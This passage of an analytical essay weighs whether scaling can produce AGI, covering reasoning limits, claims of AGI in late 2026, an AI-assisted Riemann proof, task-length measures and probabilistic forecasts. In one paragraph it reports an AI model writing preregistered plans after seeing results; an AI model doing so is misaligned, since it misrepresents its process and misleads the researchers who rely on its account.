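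Dung thinks that language models already combine ideas remarkably well. He is more cautious about causal understanding, and cites only preliminary evidence that the models represent the world at all. Astra's games add to that evidence, because what it did in them is hard to describe as mere association. It invented a compact notation to keep track of the positions of objects, the rules connecting them and the moves still to make. In an experiment where it could also run code, ARC Prize watched it write a program to find its way through a maze, add rules for fighting guards and then for patrols that moved, and check the program's predictions against what happened.

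Causes are easy to find in the games, however, because a player can press a button and see what changes. Gema and colleagues asked reasoning models to predict students' grades from facts about their lives, such as hours of study and sleep, with no way to run such experiments. Study time was the best predictor in these data. The more some models reasoned, the more weight they gave to sleep and stress, which sound plausible but had little to do with the grades. A few examples with the true grades mostly corrected the mistake, so the models could use the right relationship once shown it, but further reasoning alone tended to lead them away from it.

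### Perception and bodies

In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that no system could learn meaning from text alone. They imagined an octopus that taps an underwater cable between two islands and learns to imitate the messages people send over it. The octopus can manage small talk, but when one of the islanders describes a bear attack and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, it has no useful answer because it has never encountered a bear or a stick.

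Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, reaches a similar conclusion by comparing amounts of data. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and in that time the eyes have sent around 10<sup>14</sup> bytes to the brain. That is roughly as much data as all the text used to train a large language model, and nearly all of what the child sees concerns the physical world. Bouchard adds that AI can't yet learn from video as it learns from text, and that a lack of data or compute has not held researchers back. If so, more data or compute won't solve the problem.

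Dung answers that developers increasingly train models on more than text, and that some have connected them to robots with initial success. There has been more since. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol finished the video game *Pokémon FireRed* using only images of the screen. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96 per cent success rate. That is one task in one kind of factory, with a failure in every 25 attempts. (ARC-AGI-3 is no help here, because models receive each frame of the game as text.)

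Bender and Koller may well be right about systems that learn only from text, but few leading systems still do. Their objection now depends on whether developers can collect enough data of other kinds and find a good way to train systems on it. AGI may not need a body, since Dung defines it by cognitive capacities. But a system that understood physical space much less well than a child does would not meet his definition.

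### Long tasks

LeCun has also argued that errors must ruin long answers. If a model can't recover from a wrong token, its chance of answering correctly shrinks towards zero as the answer gets longer, just as it does under exact-match scoring. Larger models make fewer errors, but they would still be likely to fail on long enough tasks.

The weak assumption is that the model can't recover from its mistakes. Suppose it makes a mistake on 1 per cent of steps but notices and repairs nine out of ten of them. Its effective error rate is then 0.1 per cent, so it can manage tasks about ten times as long. Reasoning models often catch their own mistakes, and Astra completed long games in which it had to revise its ideas about the rules.

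Longer reasoning can also lead them from a correct answer to a wrong one. In one of Gema and colleagues' questions, someone has a board game and a video game and wants to know how many games that makes. The question also includes irrelevant remarks, such as a 13 per cent chance that the games are imported. Without extended reasoning, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 answered 2. With a large reasoning budget, it considered 2 several times but then treated the percentages as relevant and answered 26, which is 13 times 2. On questions like this, its accuracy dropped from nearly 100 per cent to between 85 and 90 per cent as it reasoned for longer. On questions with five distractions, the accuracy of DeepSeek's R1 fell from 70 per cent on its shortest answers to 30 per cent on its longest.

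Gema and colleagues designed these questions to mislead, and found no such decline on ordinary school arithmetic. The models they tested also date from 2025. But the result shows that extra computation at run time does not automatically make a model more reliable. The model has to learn during training when to stop.

### How much of the progress came from scale

The later results suggest that systems descended from language models can acquire, at least partly, each ability they were supposed to lack. How they acquired these abilities also matters for Dung's argument, and in some comparisons only one factor changed.

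| Test | Change in score (%) | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Hindsight Neglect | 44.8 → 88.3 | PaLM from 62 to 540 billion parameters, with about nine times the compute |
| Into the Unknown (choosing the more informative fact) | 47.5 → 83.4 | Same PaLM model, with reasoning steps added to the example in its prompt |
| ARC-AGI-3, public games | 13.3 → 38.3 | Same GPT-5.6 Sol, with a different harness |
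| ARC-AGI-3, semi-private games | 62.7 → 98.6 | Same Astra at the same effort, with a different harness |
| ARC-AGI-3, semi-private games | 7.8 → 62.7 | GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra, under the standard harness |

Scale explains the gain in the first row but none of the gains in the next three. The last row shows the largest gain and the most important one for the argument, but outsiders can't determine how much each cause contributed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* attributes the model to a combination of years of research and major investment in pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment.

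Results on the earlier ARC-AGI tests give more reason to credit new methods for progress, rather than scale. ARC Prize (2025) considers reasoning systems a new technology whose invention was as important as that of language models. Its report on the 2025 competition emphasises "refinement loops", in which a program proposes a solution to a puzzle, gets feedback and tries again. Some competitive entries were networks with no pretraining and only 7 million parameters, 1/25,000 as many as GPT-3.

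Dung allows for moderate adjustments but thinks AGI does not need a conceptual breakthrough, so whether the record since 2024 supports him depends on which of the two reasoning models are. They use the same kind of network and the same pretraining as earlier language models, and reinforcement learning is decades old, which favours Dung's view. But a thesis about scaling loses much of its content if every successful new method is counted as an adjustment after the fact.

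### Who has to prove what?

Dung puts the burden of proof on critics because existing models have typically turned out to have some version of whatever the critics said was missing. There has since been another example. In November 2025, Bouchard asked why language models had never produced a single correct and new idea in any field. By July 2026, OpenAI was reporting that GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding problem in graph theory.

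Critics answer that people who claim that scaling is sufficient should have to show it, because a single capacity that AGI needs and scaling cannot supply would refute the claim. Suppose that AGI requires the five ingredients discussed here, and that scaling has a 90 per cent chance of supplying each. If the chances are independent, the probability that it supplies all five is 0.9<sup>5</sup>, or 59 per cent. At 80 per cent each, the probability falls to 33 per cent. The chances are probably not independent, because a method that supplies one ingredient may well help with others. That would raise both figures, but confidence about each ingredient would still not justify equal confidence about all five together.

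Failing to find an ability that scaling cannot supply also means little if the relevant abilities have not been tested. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that several proposed dimensions of general intelligence have not been directly tested on Astra.

The critics are right to reject the ambitious conclusion that scaling will probably suffice. Dung's challenge to them is a reasonable request for a testable claim, but their failure to meet it would not show that nothing is missing. A critic who goes further and says that AGI will not come this century takes on the burden of proof. Bouchard avoids that claim. The essay puts the chance of AGI before the end of 2032 at less than one in a thousand, but Bouchard accepts that the necessary knowledge might arrive soon or might take more than a century, and does not object to people who say they have no idea when AGI will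 come.

In a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), 76 per cent of respondents thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" to yield AGI was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to succeed. The results appeared in March 2025 in the report of the AAAI's presidential panel on the future of AI research. The 475 respondents, about two-thirds of them academics, chose to take part, so they may not represent the field.

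The survey is also dated, because respondents answered it when reasoning models were new, a year or more before the full launch of ARC-AGI-3. "Current approaches" would cover more today. Respondents could also doubt scaling without doubting AGI. Someone who thought AGI needed one more invention, and expected that invention within ten years, could have answered "very unlikely".

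## How close to AGI are the systems of late 2026 judged to be?

In September 2026, two of the best-known people in the AI industry claimed that AGI already exists, or very nearly does. If it does, nobody can rule it out for this century.

### Claims that AGI has arrived

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that people might one day date the arrival of AGI to about this model, and he ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era". *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026) reports that Brockman personally believes OpenAI has reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualifies.

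Three days later, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced that AGI had arrived. He was less guarded than Brockman, and he had a commercial interest in the claim because Nvidia sells AI chips. Revell (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*, reports that OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia processors and that 400,000 more are coming. This was Huang's second such declaration of the year, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*.

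Neither man gave a definition or a test by which anyone could check what he said. That is a larger problem than their commercial interest, which doesn't make their claims false. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* quotes Gary Marcus's reply that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Days before the launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly called AGI "a very poorly defined term". OpenAI did not formally claim in its launch materials to have built AGI, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*.

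The AGI Society, which runs a conference and a journal on the subject, responded by comparing Astra with proposed tests of general intelligence, and concluded that none is generally accepted. The tests measure very different things. In Turing's imitation game, a machine has to pass for a person in conversation. The comparison's only evidence on this test comes from earlier GPT models. In the coffee test, named after Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, a robot has to make coffee in a stranger's kitchen. To pass Nils Nilsson's employment test, a system has to do the jobs that people do for a living. Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage have a list of ten tasks and would take success on eight as strong evidence of generality, but Forrester objects that several of them describe something closer to superintelligence. The computer scientist Toby Walsh, quoted in Information Age's *OpenAI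 says the AGI era is here* (2026), thinks the "general" in AGI probably means there will never be a single test.

AGI Society also distinguishes what a single system can do from what several systems have achieved between them. In September, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. An internal model more capable than Astra produced the solution, and OpenAI used Astra only to formalise and check it. AGI in Dung's sense is one system that can do nearly everything, so a list of feats by several systems doesn't show that any one of them is general.

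### Three definitions

OpenAI's Charter has long defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In November 2026, Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, proposed a narrower definition in his newsletter One Useful Thing, under which AGI would be as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people can do with a computer. He leaves out physical work and dealing with other people, and he notes that this excludes most actual jobs.

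| Definition | What a system must do | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Dung | Surpass humans in all or virtually all cognitive capacities | Unmet |
| OpenAI's Charter | Outperform humans, largely on its own, at most economically valuable work | Disputed; the published scores do not establish it |
| Mollick | Match most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer | "Almost" met, in his judgement |

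Brockman's belief that OpenAI has reached AGI is the main reason to call it disputed whether the economic definition has been met. The published evidence is mostly OpenAI's own test scores. On OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well a model operates a computer, Astra scored 72.6 per cent and took about 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7 per cent and took 75 minutes. Astra also scored 59.3 per cent on a set of realistic office tasks and 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench, which tests whether a model can automate workflows with many steps. This is fast progress, but Astra fails more than half the time on AutomationBench, so it would outperform people at such work only if they failed even more often. The Charter's definition also covers physical work, including nursing, building and farming.

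Mollick tested his own definition by giving Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 some large projects before its public launch. He asked it to start a business that would earn $20,000 a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. Fable considered 22 ideas and chose a service that tells equipment sellers which parks and water projects local governments are planning, then read the public agendas of 201 cities and counties to produce the first issues. The same work from a team of MBA students would have impressed Mollick. He stopped the experiment before learning whether Fable could run the business, which Fable estimated had a 20 to 40 per cent chance of success.

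He also asked Fable for original research. It estimated that company registrations rose about 17 per cent when Colorado cut its filing fee from $50 to $1, and fell by about as much when the UK raised its fee from £12 to £50. Later records showed no comparable change in business activity, which suggests that many of the extra companies did very little. Mollick thinks the paper is better than he would expect from second-year doctoral students. But it was 182 pages long, because Fable answered every criticism with a new analysis and never cut anything. He had also asked it to preregister its methods, but it wrote some of the plans after seeing earlier results.

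A third project was a website based on a famously hard literature course that W. H. Auden taught in 1941. Fable's first version was accurate but joyless, and its next was a children's game about ringing bells. Fable fixed each problem within minutes of being told about it, but did not find any of them itself. Mollick calls the result "Jagged AGI". These are one person's impressions of one model, and no human experts did the same projects for comparison. But the projects cover a wider range of work than most benchmarks, and a test with a fixed answer would miss Fable's recurring weakness, poor judgement of its own output.

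That weakness matters more under Dung's definition, and there are others. In April 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said he thinks AI systems still need to learn continually from experience, remember what matters over long stretches of work and reason more consistently (Tom's Guide, *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*, 2026). The newsletter writer Zvi said in late November that AIs "remain remarkably bad" at writing, although he also quotes the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks calling Google's Gemini Neon great at it. Dung's "virtually all" allows a few exceptions, but learning, memory and judgement are too central to be among them.

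Shane Legg, DeepMind's co-founder and chief AGI scientist, has suggested a way to settle such disputes. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*, he distinguishes *minimal AGI*, which can do the cognitive tasks that most people typically do, from *full AGI*, which covers the whole range of human cognition, including new scientific theories and symphonies. To show that a system has reached minimal AGI, testers would first give it a comprehensive set of typical human tasks. Teams with access to every detail of the system would then spend months looking for something it could not do. Mollick found gaps in Fable with a handful of projects, but some of them may not count against minimal AGI, since most people could not have written the paper.

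### The mathematics of November

Two months after Brockman and Huang spoke, the evidence from mathematics became much stronger. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had developed with an internal version of Claude over about six weeks. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns how the prime numbers are spread among the whole numbers. It is one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. Alpöge released the proof as some 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof, and published no conventional paper.

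Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* explains that Lean confirms that an argument proves the statement at the top of the file, but not that this statement is the Riemann Hypothesis, so reviewers had to check both. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched the version of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's standard mathematics library, and several separately written programs accepted the proof. The next day, the organisations that maintain Lean and Mathlib announced "full confidence" that the proof was correct, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Michael Rubinstein at the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors.

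Recognition from mathematicians takes longer. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Clay Institute requires a suitable publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by the profession before it considers awarding the prize. In early December the institute had still not decided how to treat a proof that relied so heavily on AI. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes the Fields medallist James Maynard, who was excited by the result but noted that no human yet fully understands it. A rewrite of about 76,000 lines, which may make the proof easier to understand, has since passed independent checks.

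Claude did some of the hardest mathematics anyone has done, but Alpöge, a specialist, chose the approach. This division of labour matters for the question of AGI. The approach adapts a 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics. That proof depends on a tool from calculus that fails for whole numbers. By his own account, Alpöge replaced that tool with a sequence of transformations, and Claude determined how long the sequence had to be. He writes that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end, and admits that he is not yet an expert in the parts it worked out.

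VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) describes other results from that month, which have been verified to very different degrees. On 23 November, Anthropic and OpenAI released separate proofs that two classes of algebraic problems, VP and VNP, are different, which would settle a 1979 conjecture if correct. Lean accepted both proofs. But Anthropic's paper acknowledges that only AI readers had judged whether its formal statements match the mathematical claims, whereas people had checked this for the Riemann proof. In physics, Nathaniel Craig and Astra proposed a way to define the Standard Model, the theory of the known particles, on a discrete grid of points. Craig calls it far more an answer in principle than in practice. Venkatesa Chandrasekaran, of Stanford and OpenAI, used Astra to write an 83-page preprint on quantum gravity, which other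 physicists contest and nobody has verified.

The Riemann proof makes it hard to argue that these systems only recombine what people have already written. It is weaker evidence of generality, because mathematics suits them unusually well. A program can check whether a proof works, both in training and during the search, so the model can try a huge number of ideas and keep the ones that succeed. Few other kinds of work can be checked this way. Inc. Russia points out that research in physics, chemistry and biology also needs real experiments, which AI can't speed up.

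Choosing what to work on is harder to test. Anthropic's TASTE benchmark is meant to measure judgement about which AI safety research is worthwhile. Zvi reports that once testers remove a shortcut, scores decline over time, especially for OpenAI's models, and eventually fall below chance. Newer models might have worse taste in research, or they might only disagree with the people who wrote the answers. If experts disagree about the right answer, a benchmark may not show which is true.

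### How long a task can they finish?

AI systems can also be compared with people by the length of the tasks they can complete. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, gives them tasks, mostly in software, and records how long a skilled person needs for each. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR put this at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview, tested in March 2026, reached at least 16 hours.

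METR warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so the method can't measure how much further Astra or Fable 5.2 has got. In March 2026, METR also corrected a modelling assumption, which lowered recent models' values by up to 20 per cent.

A horizon of 16 hours also sounds more dependable than it is. Suppose a model is equally likely to fail in every hour of a task. If it completes 16-hour tasks half the time, its chance of completing a task of *t* hours is

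$$P(t) = 0.5^{\,t/16}$$

This gives a 90 per cent chance of success on a task of about two and a half hours and 99 per cent on one of 14 minutes. An employer who needed near-certainty would have to check the work several times an hour. METR's tasks also have clear instructions and a definite result, so they leave out the work of finding out what the client wants or noticing that a plan is no longer worth pursuing.

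### What forecasters expect

Few forecasters go as far as Huang. Forecasts for AGI range from 2028 to mid-century or later. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest survey, in which the research group AI Impacts polled 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts as well as superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting other events. Metaculus, a website where volunteers make forecasts, has two main questions about AGI. They require different combinations of tests, and only the harder one includes robotics.

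The AI Futures Project uses a model of how AI might speed up its own development. *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* (一色, 2026) gives the dates from the December 2025 version. The table also includes Hassabis and Legg, who have inside knowledge of the leading systems but work for a company that is trying to build AGI.

| Forecaster and date | What they forecast | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, October 2023 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | 50% by 2047 |
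| AI Futures Project, December 2025 | AI automates coding; superintelligence | May 2031; July 2034 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, April–May 2026 | AI beats a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 80% before 2100; if so, median year 2050 (superforecasters: 2047) |
| Metaculus, July 2026 (about 1,800 and 1,900 forecasters) | "Weakly general AI"; "first general AI system" | August 2028; October 2032 |
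| Hassabis, October 2026 | AGI | 2028 or 2029 |
| Legg, November 2026 | AGI, presumably the minimal kind | 65% by 2028 |

The Institute gives an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Its median date of 2050 applies only if that happens, so the two figures together imply a probability of about 40 per cent (0.8 × 0.5) by 2050. By the panel's forecast, AGI therefore becomes more likely than not only after 2050.

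Part of the disagreement is about what counts as AGI. A minimal AGI has to do what most people can do, while the Institute's definition requires a system to beat an excellent lawyer at law and an excellent engineer at engineering. Legg expects full AGI three to six years after the minimal kind, which would put it in the early 2030s. Wording alone can matter even more. AI Impacts also asked its respondents when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people. The aggregate answer was 2116, compared with 2047 for the similar question about every task. Since the same researchers gave answers almost 70 years apart, a 20-year difference between groups is not surprising.

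Forecasters also disagree about whether to trust the trend in METR's time horizons, which have recently doubled about every four months. Starting from 16 hours in March 2026, seven more doublings would give about 2,000 hours, roughly a working year, by the summer of 2028. Forecasters who expect this and think a system able to do a year's work is close to AGI will arrive at dates like those of Hassabis, but there is no reason to do so if the tasks METR can score are thought to differ in kind from most work. Malcolm Murray, an AI risk expert quoted in Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, argues that the real world has enormous inertia and that AI would need many more practical skills to cope with it.

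### How earlier forecasts have fared

Nobody can score a forecast for 2047 yet, but some forecasters have already moved their dates earlier. The researchers in AI Impacts' survey moved their date for machines doing every task from 2060 to 2047 within a year. Hassabis told a reporter in December 2025 that AGI might be five to ten years away, then suggested around 2030 in May 2026, and by October had settled on 2028 or 2029. The Forecasting Research Institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

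The AI Futures Project made the opposite mistake. Its April 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, depicted AI that could program fully autonomously in 2027. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, called that the most likely year, though some of his colleagues expected it to happen later. Eight months later, the group's model forecast this for the early 2030s, and Kokotajlo wrote that progress seemed somewhat slower than in the scenario. The group has since updated its forecasts again. Errors in both directions are a reason to give wide ranges.

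Legg's forecast has been unusually steady. ITHome's *谷歌 DeepMind 联合创始人：到 2028 年人类有 50% 的可能实现 AGI* traces his estimate of a 50 per cent chance of AGI by 2028 to a blog post from late 2011, years before GPT-1, and he gave the same figure in December 2025. He could keep it for 14 years partly because a 50 per cent forecast is hard to refute. He said in 2023 that he would not be surprised if AGI had not arrived by 2028.

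All the forecasts in the table except Legg's latest came before the Riemann proof, and the surveys also came before Astra. The researchers whom AI Impacts polled in 2023 had not seen a reasoning model. The Institute's forecast of 2050 may therefore be out of date, though some forecasters might not now give a much earlier year. Legg raised his estimate on 25 November, five days after Alpöge's announcement, but only from 50% to a little under two-thirds.

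## What does uncertainty about AGI allow anyone to conclude?

Forecasters looking at much the same systems predict AGI at dates ranging from 2028 to the next century. Dung's modest conclusion rests on the principle that such uncertainty counts against extreme confidence in either direction. Readers can easily take this principle to support more than it does.

### A principle that cuts both ways

If being extremely confident means being at least 99 per cent sure, Dung's principle forbids only probabilities outside the range of 1 to 99 per cent for AGI by 2100. Estimates of 3 per cent and 97 per cent both comply with it.

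Not knowing whether AGI will arrive by 2100 doesn't make the odds even. If we give equal probability to two outcomes, AGI by 2100 and no AGI by 2100, AGI this century has a probability of one-half. If we instead give equal probability to three outcomes, AGI before 2060, AGI between 2060 and 2100, and no AGI by 2100, it has a probability of two-thirds. The results differ only because the outcomes are listed differently, so neither probability is evidence about AGI.

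Someone who is uncertain about AGI can also deny a narrow claim more confidently than a broad one. Suppose someone gives AGI by 2100 a 60 per cent chance, spread evenly over the 74 years from 2027. Each year then gets about 0.8 per cent. This person has little idea when AGI will come, so they can be more than 99 per cent sure that it won't come in 2063. Denying AGI by 2100 is a broader claim, because it rules out AGI in all 74 years and by every method that anyone might use.

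A critic can argue that AGI this century is a narrow claim by listing what AGI requires. If it needed ten independent breakthroughs, each with an even chance of happening by 2100, the chance of all ten would be about 1 in 1,000. This is a legitimate way to reach a confident denial, but the critic has to show that AGI can't be reached without all ten and that success with one wouldn't help with the others. Those are substantial claims about AI, and uncertainty about AGI is not evidence for them.

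The principle also limits Dung's ambitious conclusion that scaling will probably suffice for AGI, because that conclusion is itself a technological forecast. Dung doesn't contradict himself, since he calls his argument tentative and "probably" is far short of certainty. But anyone who dismisses a sceptic's forecast because technology is unpredictable can't then accept a 75-year projection of computing power at face value.

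The principle pulls both enthusiasts and sceptics towards the estimate they would hold without their arguments. Suppose the scaling argument convinces an enthusiast that AGI by 2100 is 80 per cent likely, while a sceptic has an argument for 1 per cent. Both then accept a 50 per cent chance that arguments of this kind are worthless, in which case they would fall back on 20 per cent. The enthusiast's estimate drops to 50 per cent and the sceptic's rises to 10.5 per cent. The main remaining question is what the fallback estimate should be.

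### From possible to likely

When people say that AGI can't be ruled out, they may mean any of several things.

| Claim about AGI by 2100 | Meaning | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| It is possible | No law of nature prevents it | Human brains are physical systems with general intelligence |
| The evidence does not exclude it | Nothing we know shows that it will not happen | The lack of a good argument for a barrier that will last until 2100 |
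| Its probability is not negligible | The chance is large enough to matter, say above 1 per cent | The record of comparable research, and the progress of current systems |
| It is likely | The chance is above 50 per cent | Good reason to think that a known method will suffice or that someone will find another |

Each claim in the table implies those above it, but not those below. For example, a tiger in the kitchen is possible, but one look rules it out. Before the draw, someone with one lottery ticket in ten million can't rule out winning, but the chance is negligible. A house with a 10 per cent risk of flooding needs insurance, even though a flood is unlikely.

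In each case, how far down the table we can go depends on the information we have, whether that is a look into the room, the number of tickets, or the record of past floods. Ignorance doesn't let us go further. A person who has no idea how many tickets there are can't exclude winning, but has no grounds for calling the chance either negligible or substantial. To get from "not excluded" to "not negligible" for AGI, we need information about its likelihood comparable to the number of tickets.

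### Seventy years without AGI

Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy tried to supply one in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021). He imagines someone who goes into isolation in 1956, when AI research began, and learns each year only how much effort went into the field and that there is still no AGI. He asks what this person should expect. He defines AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human and at no greater cost, which is a little less demanding than Dung's definition.

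In the simplest version of the model, as Epoch AI's *Grokking semi-informative priors* explains, each calendar year is a trial with the same chance of success. Nobody knows that chance, so we start with an estimate and lower it after every failure. If the estimate for the first year is 1/*N*, then after *n* failed years the estimate for the next one is

$$\frac{1}{N + n/v}$$

The larger *v* is, the less failures change the first estimate. Davidson usually sets *v* to 1, so a first-year chance of 1 in 100 falls to 1 in 200 after a hundred failures. With *N* = 2 and *v* = 1, this is the rule of succession, which the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace used to estimate the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow.

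To find the chance of success within the next *m* years, we multiply the chances of failing in each year and subtract the result from 1. With *v* = 1, nearly everything in the product cancels:

$$1 - \frac{N+n-1}{N+n}\cdot\frac{N+n}{N+n+1}\cdots\frac{N+n+m-2}{N+n+m-1} \;=\; \frac{m}{N+n+m-1}$$

Davidson counts 64 years without AGI as failures by the end of 2020. If there is still no AGI by the end of 2026, *n* will be 70, and the chance of AGI in the 74 years to the end of 2100 will be 74/(*N* + 143).

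| Chance of success in the first year | Years of research needed for an even chance, as seen from 1956 | Chance of AGI by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (Laplace) | 1 | 51% |
| 1 in 100 | 99 | 30% |
| 1 in 300 | 299 | 17% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 999 | 6.5% |
| 1 in 3,000 | 2,999 | 2.4% |

Every row uses the same seventy failures, so the difference between 51 and 2.4 per cent comes entirely from the first estimate. The rule therefore can't replace judgement about how hard AGI looked at the start.

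Laplace's estimate of 51 per cent is no more reliable than a coin toss. The method behind it implies that the researchers of 1956 had a 50 per cent chance of building AGI in their first year and a 91 per cent chance in their first ten. As with listing outcomes, the answer also depends on an arbitrary choice, in this case the unit of time. With two-year trials, the chance for the first decade is 83 per cent, and with one-month trials it is 99 per cent.

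Seventy years without AGI count heavily against Laplace's rule. Suppose that in 1956 someone gave equal weight to first-year chances of 1 in 2 (Laplace's rule), 1 in 300 and 1 in 1,000. Under Laplace's rule, the probability of AGI by now was 98.6 per cent. Since AGI has not arrived, the rule keeps less than 1 per cent of the total weight, and the weighted average of the three puts the chance of AGI by 2100 at about 11.5 per cent.

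Davidson chooses the first estimate by comparing AGI with other goals. He lists eleven very significant advances that scientific and technical fields achieved, with a median time of 75 years. Allowing for the failures such a list leaves out, he suggests a 25 per cent chance of success in a century of effort, which implies a 1 in 300 chance in the first year. Mathematicians have resolved notable conjectures at a rate of about 1 in 170 a year, though he doubts that a conjecture is much like AGI. The rarity of inventions that transform work and society suggests a chance of less than 1 in 130. He settles on a range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. He calls all of these comparisons fairly weak and thinks a reasonable person could differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more.

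Even so, only an extreme starting estimate brings the chance close to zero. For the chance of AGI by 2100 to fall below 1 per cent, the first-year chance must be less than about 1 in 7,250. Someone in 1956 would have needed to believe that AGI would probably take more than seven thousand years of research. Seventy years of failed attempts make little difference, because someone who expected AGI to take a thousand years would lower their estimate for the next year only from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,070.

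Seventy years may be the wrong count, since people have tried to automate their work for as long as there have been societies. Davidson considers counting from 5000 BC, but gives ancient years less weight because technology changed slowly then. Weighting the years by economic growth adds the equivalent of 220 failed years before 1956. With a first-year chance of 1 in 300, this lowers the chance of AGI by 2100 from 17 per cent to 11.

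A much lower figure needs a different kind of reason, such as a very good argument that AGI is impossible or an expectation that research will stop. To end up below 1 per cent now, a person using the 1 in 300 figure would have needed to be about 93 per cent sure in 1956 that AGI was impossible. A nuclear war or an effective global ban could prevent AGI even if Dung is right that humanity *can* build it. But an even chance that research stops permanently tomorrow would only halve the 17 per cent.

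### Adding the evidence from scaling

The person in isolation has never heard of GPT-3 or of what later models have done. To add such evidence, we can use Bayes' rule, which is simplest in terms of odds (a probability of 17 per cent is odds of about 0.2 to 1):

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{evidence if AGI comes by 2100})}{P(\text{evidence if it does not})}$$

The fraction on the right shows how strongly the evidence favours AGI. Nobody has measured it for the record of scaling, but we can work out what different values would imply.

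| First-year chance | Before the evidence | Evidence 3 times as likely if AGI is coming | Evidence 10 times as likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 51% | 76% | 91% |
| 1 in 300 | 17% | 38% | 67% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 6.5% | 17% | 41% |

The fraction is surely greater than 1. If AGI is coming this century, we should expect general systems that improve at many tasks at once. If it isn't, we might have expected AI to remain a collection of narrow programs, as it was for most of its history. AI has also gained, at least in part, abilities that critics said it lacked.

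There are good reasons not to make it very large, though. Scores would also rise with scale if progress were heading for a ceiling somewhat below AGI. A jump that comes from the metric adds no evidence beyond the underlying trend. And the successes of successive models are not independent evidence. If GPT-5 does well, we expect its successor to do well whether or not AGI is near, so it would be wrong to multiply the odds again for every new model or benchmark.

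These considerations leave room for honest disagreement about the ambitious conclusion. To think AGI more likely than not, someone who starts with a 17 per cent probability needs evidence about five times as likely if AGI is coming as if it is not. Someone who starts at 6.5 per cent needs evidence more than fourteen times as likely. These figures cover AGI by any route, so the claim that scaling will produce it needs still stronger evidence. The modest conclusion, that AGI this century cannot be ruled out, is much safer. Lowering the probability from 17 per cent to below 1 would take evidence about twenty times as likely if AGI is not coming as if it is.

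Scaling can also affect the model through what counts as a trial. If each calendar year is a trial, 1960 counts as much as 2026, though researchers now do far more in a year. Davidson also tried counting each 1 per cent increase in the total research effort so far as a trial and, in another version, increases in training compute. Both were growing fast, so the coming years contained many trials. His central estimate for AGI by 2036 rose from 4 per cent with calendar years to 8 per cent with research effort and 15 per cent with compute. If compute grows more slowly later in the century, each of those years will contain fewer compute-based trials.

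He combined these versions, gave some weight to AGI being impossible, and estimated a 20 per cent chance of AGI by 2100, with a range of 5 to 35 per cent. He published the estimate in 2021, before ChatGPT, as a starting point that people should update with what they know about actual systems. At the time, he said AI was not close to matching people at tasks such as running a company, writing a novel and doing scientific research. His claim about scientific research looks considerably weaker now.

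### Ignorance and other speculative technologies

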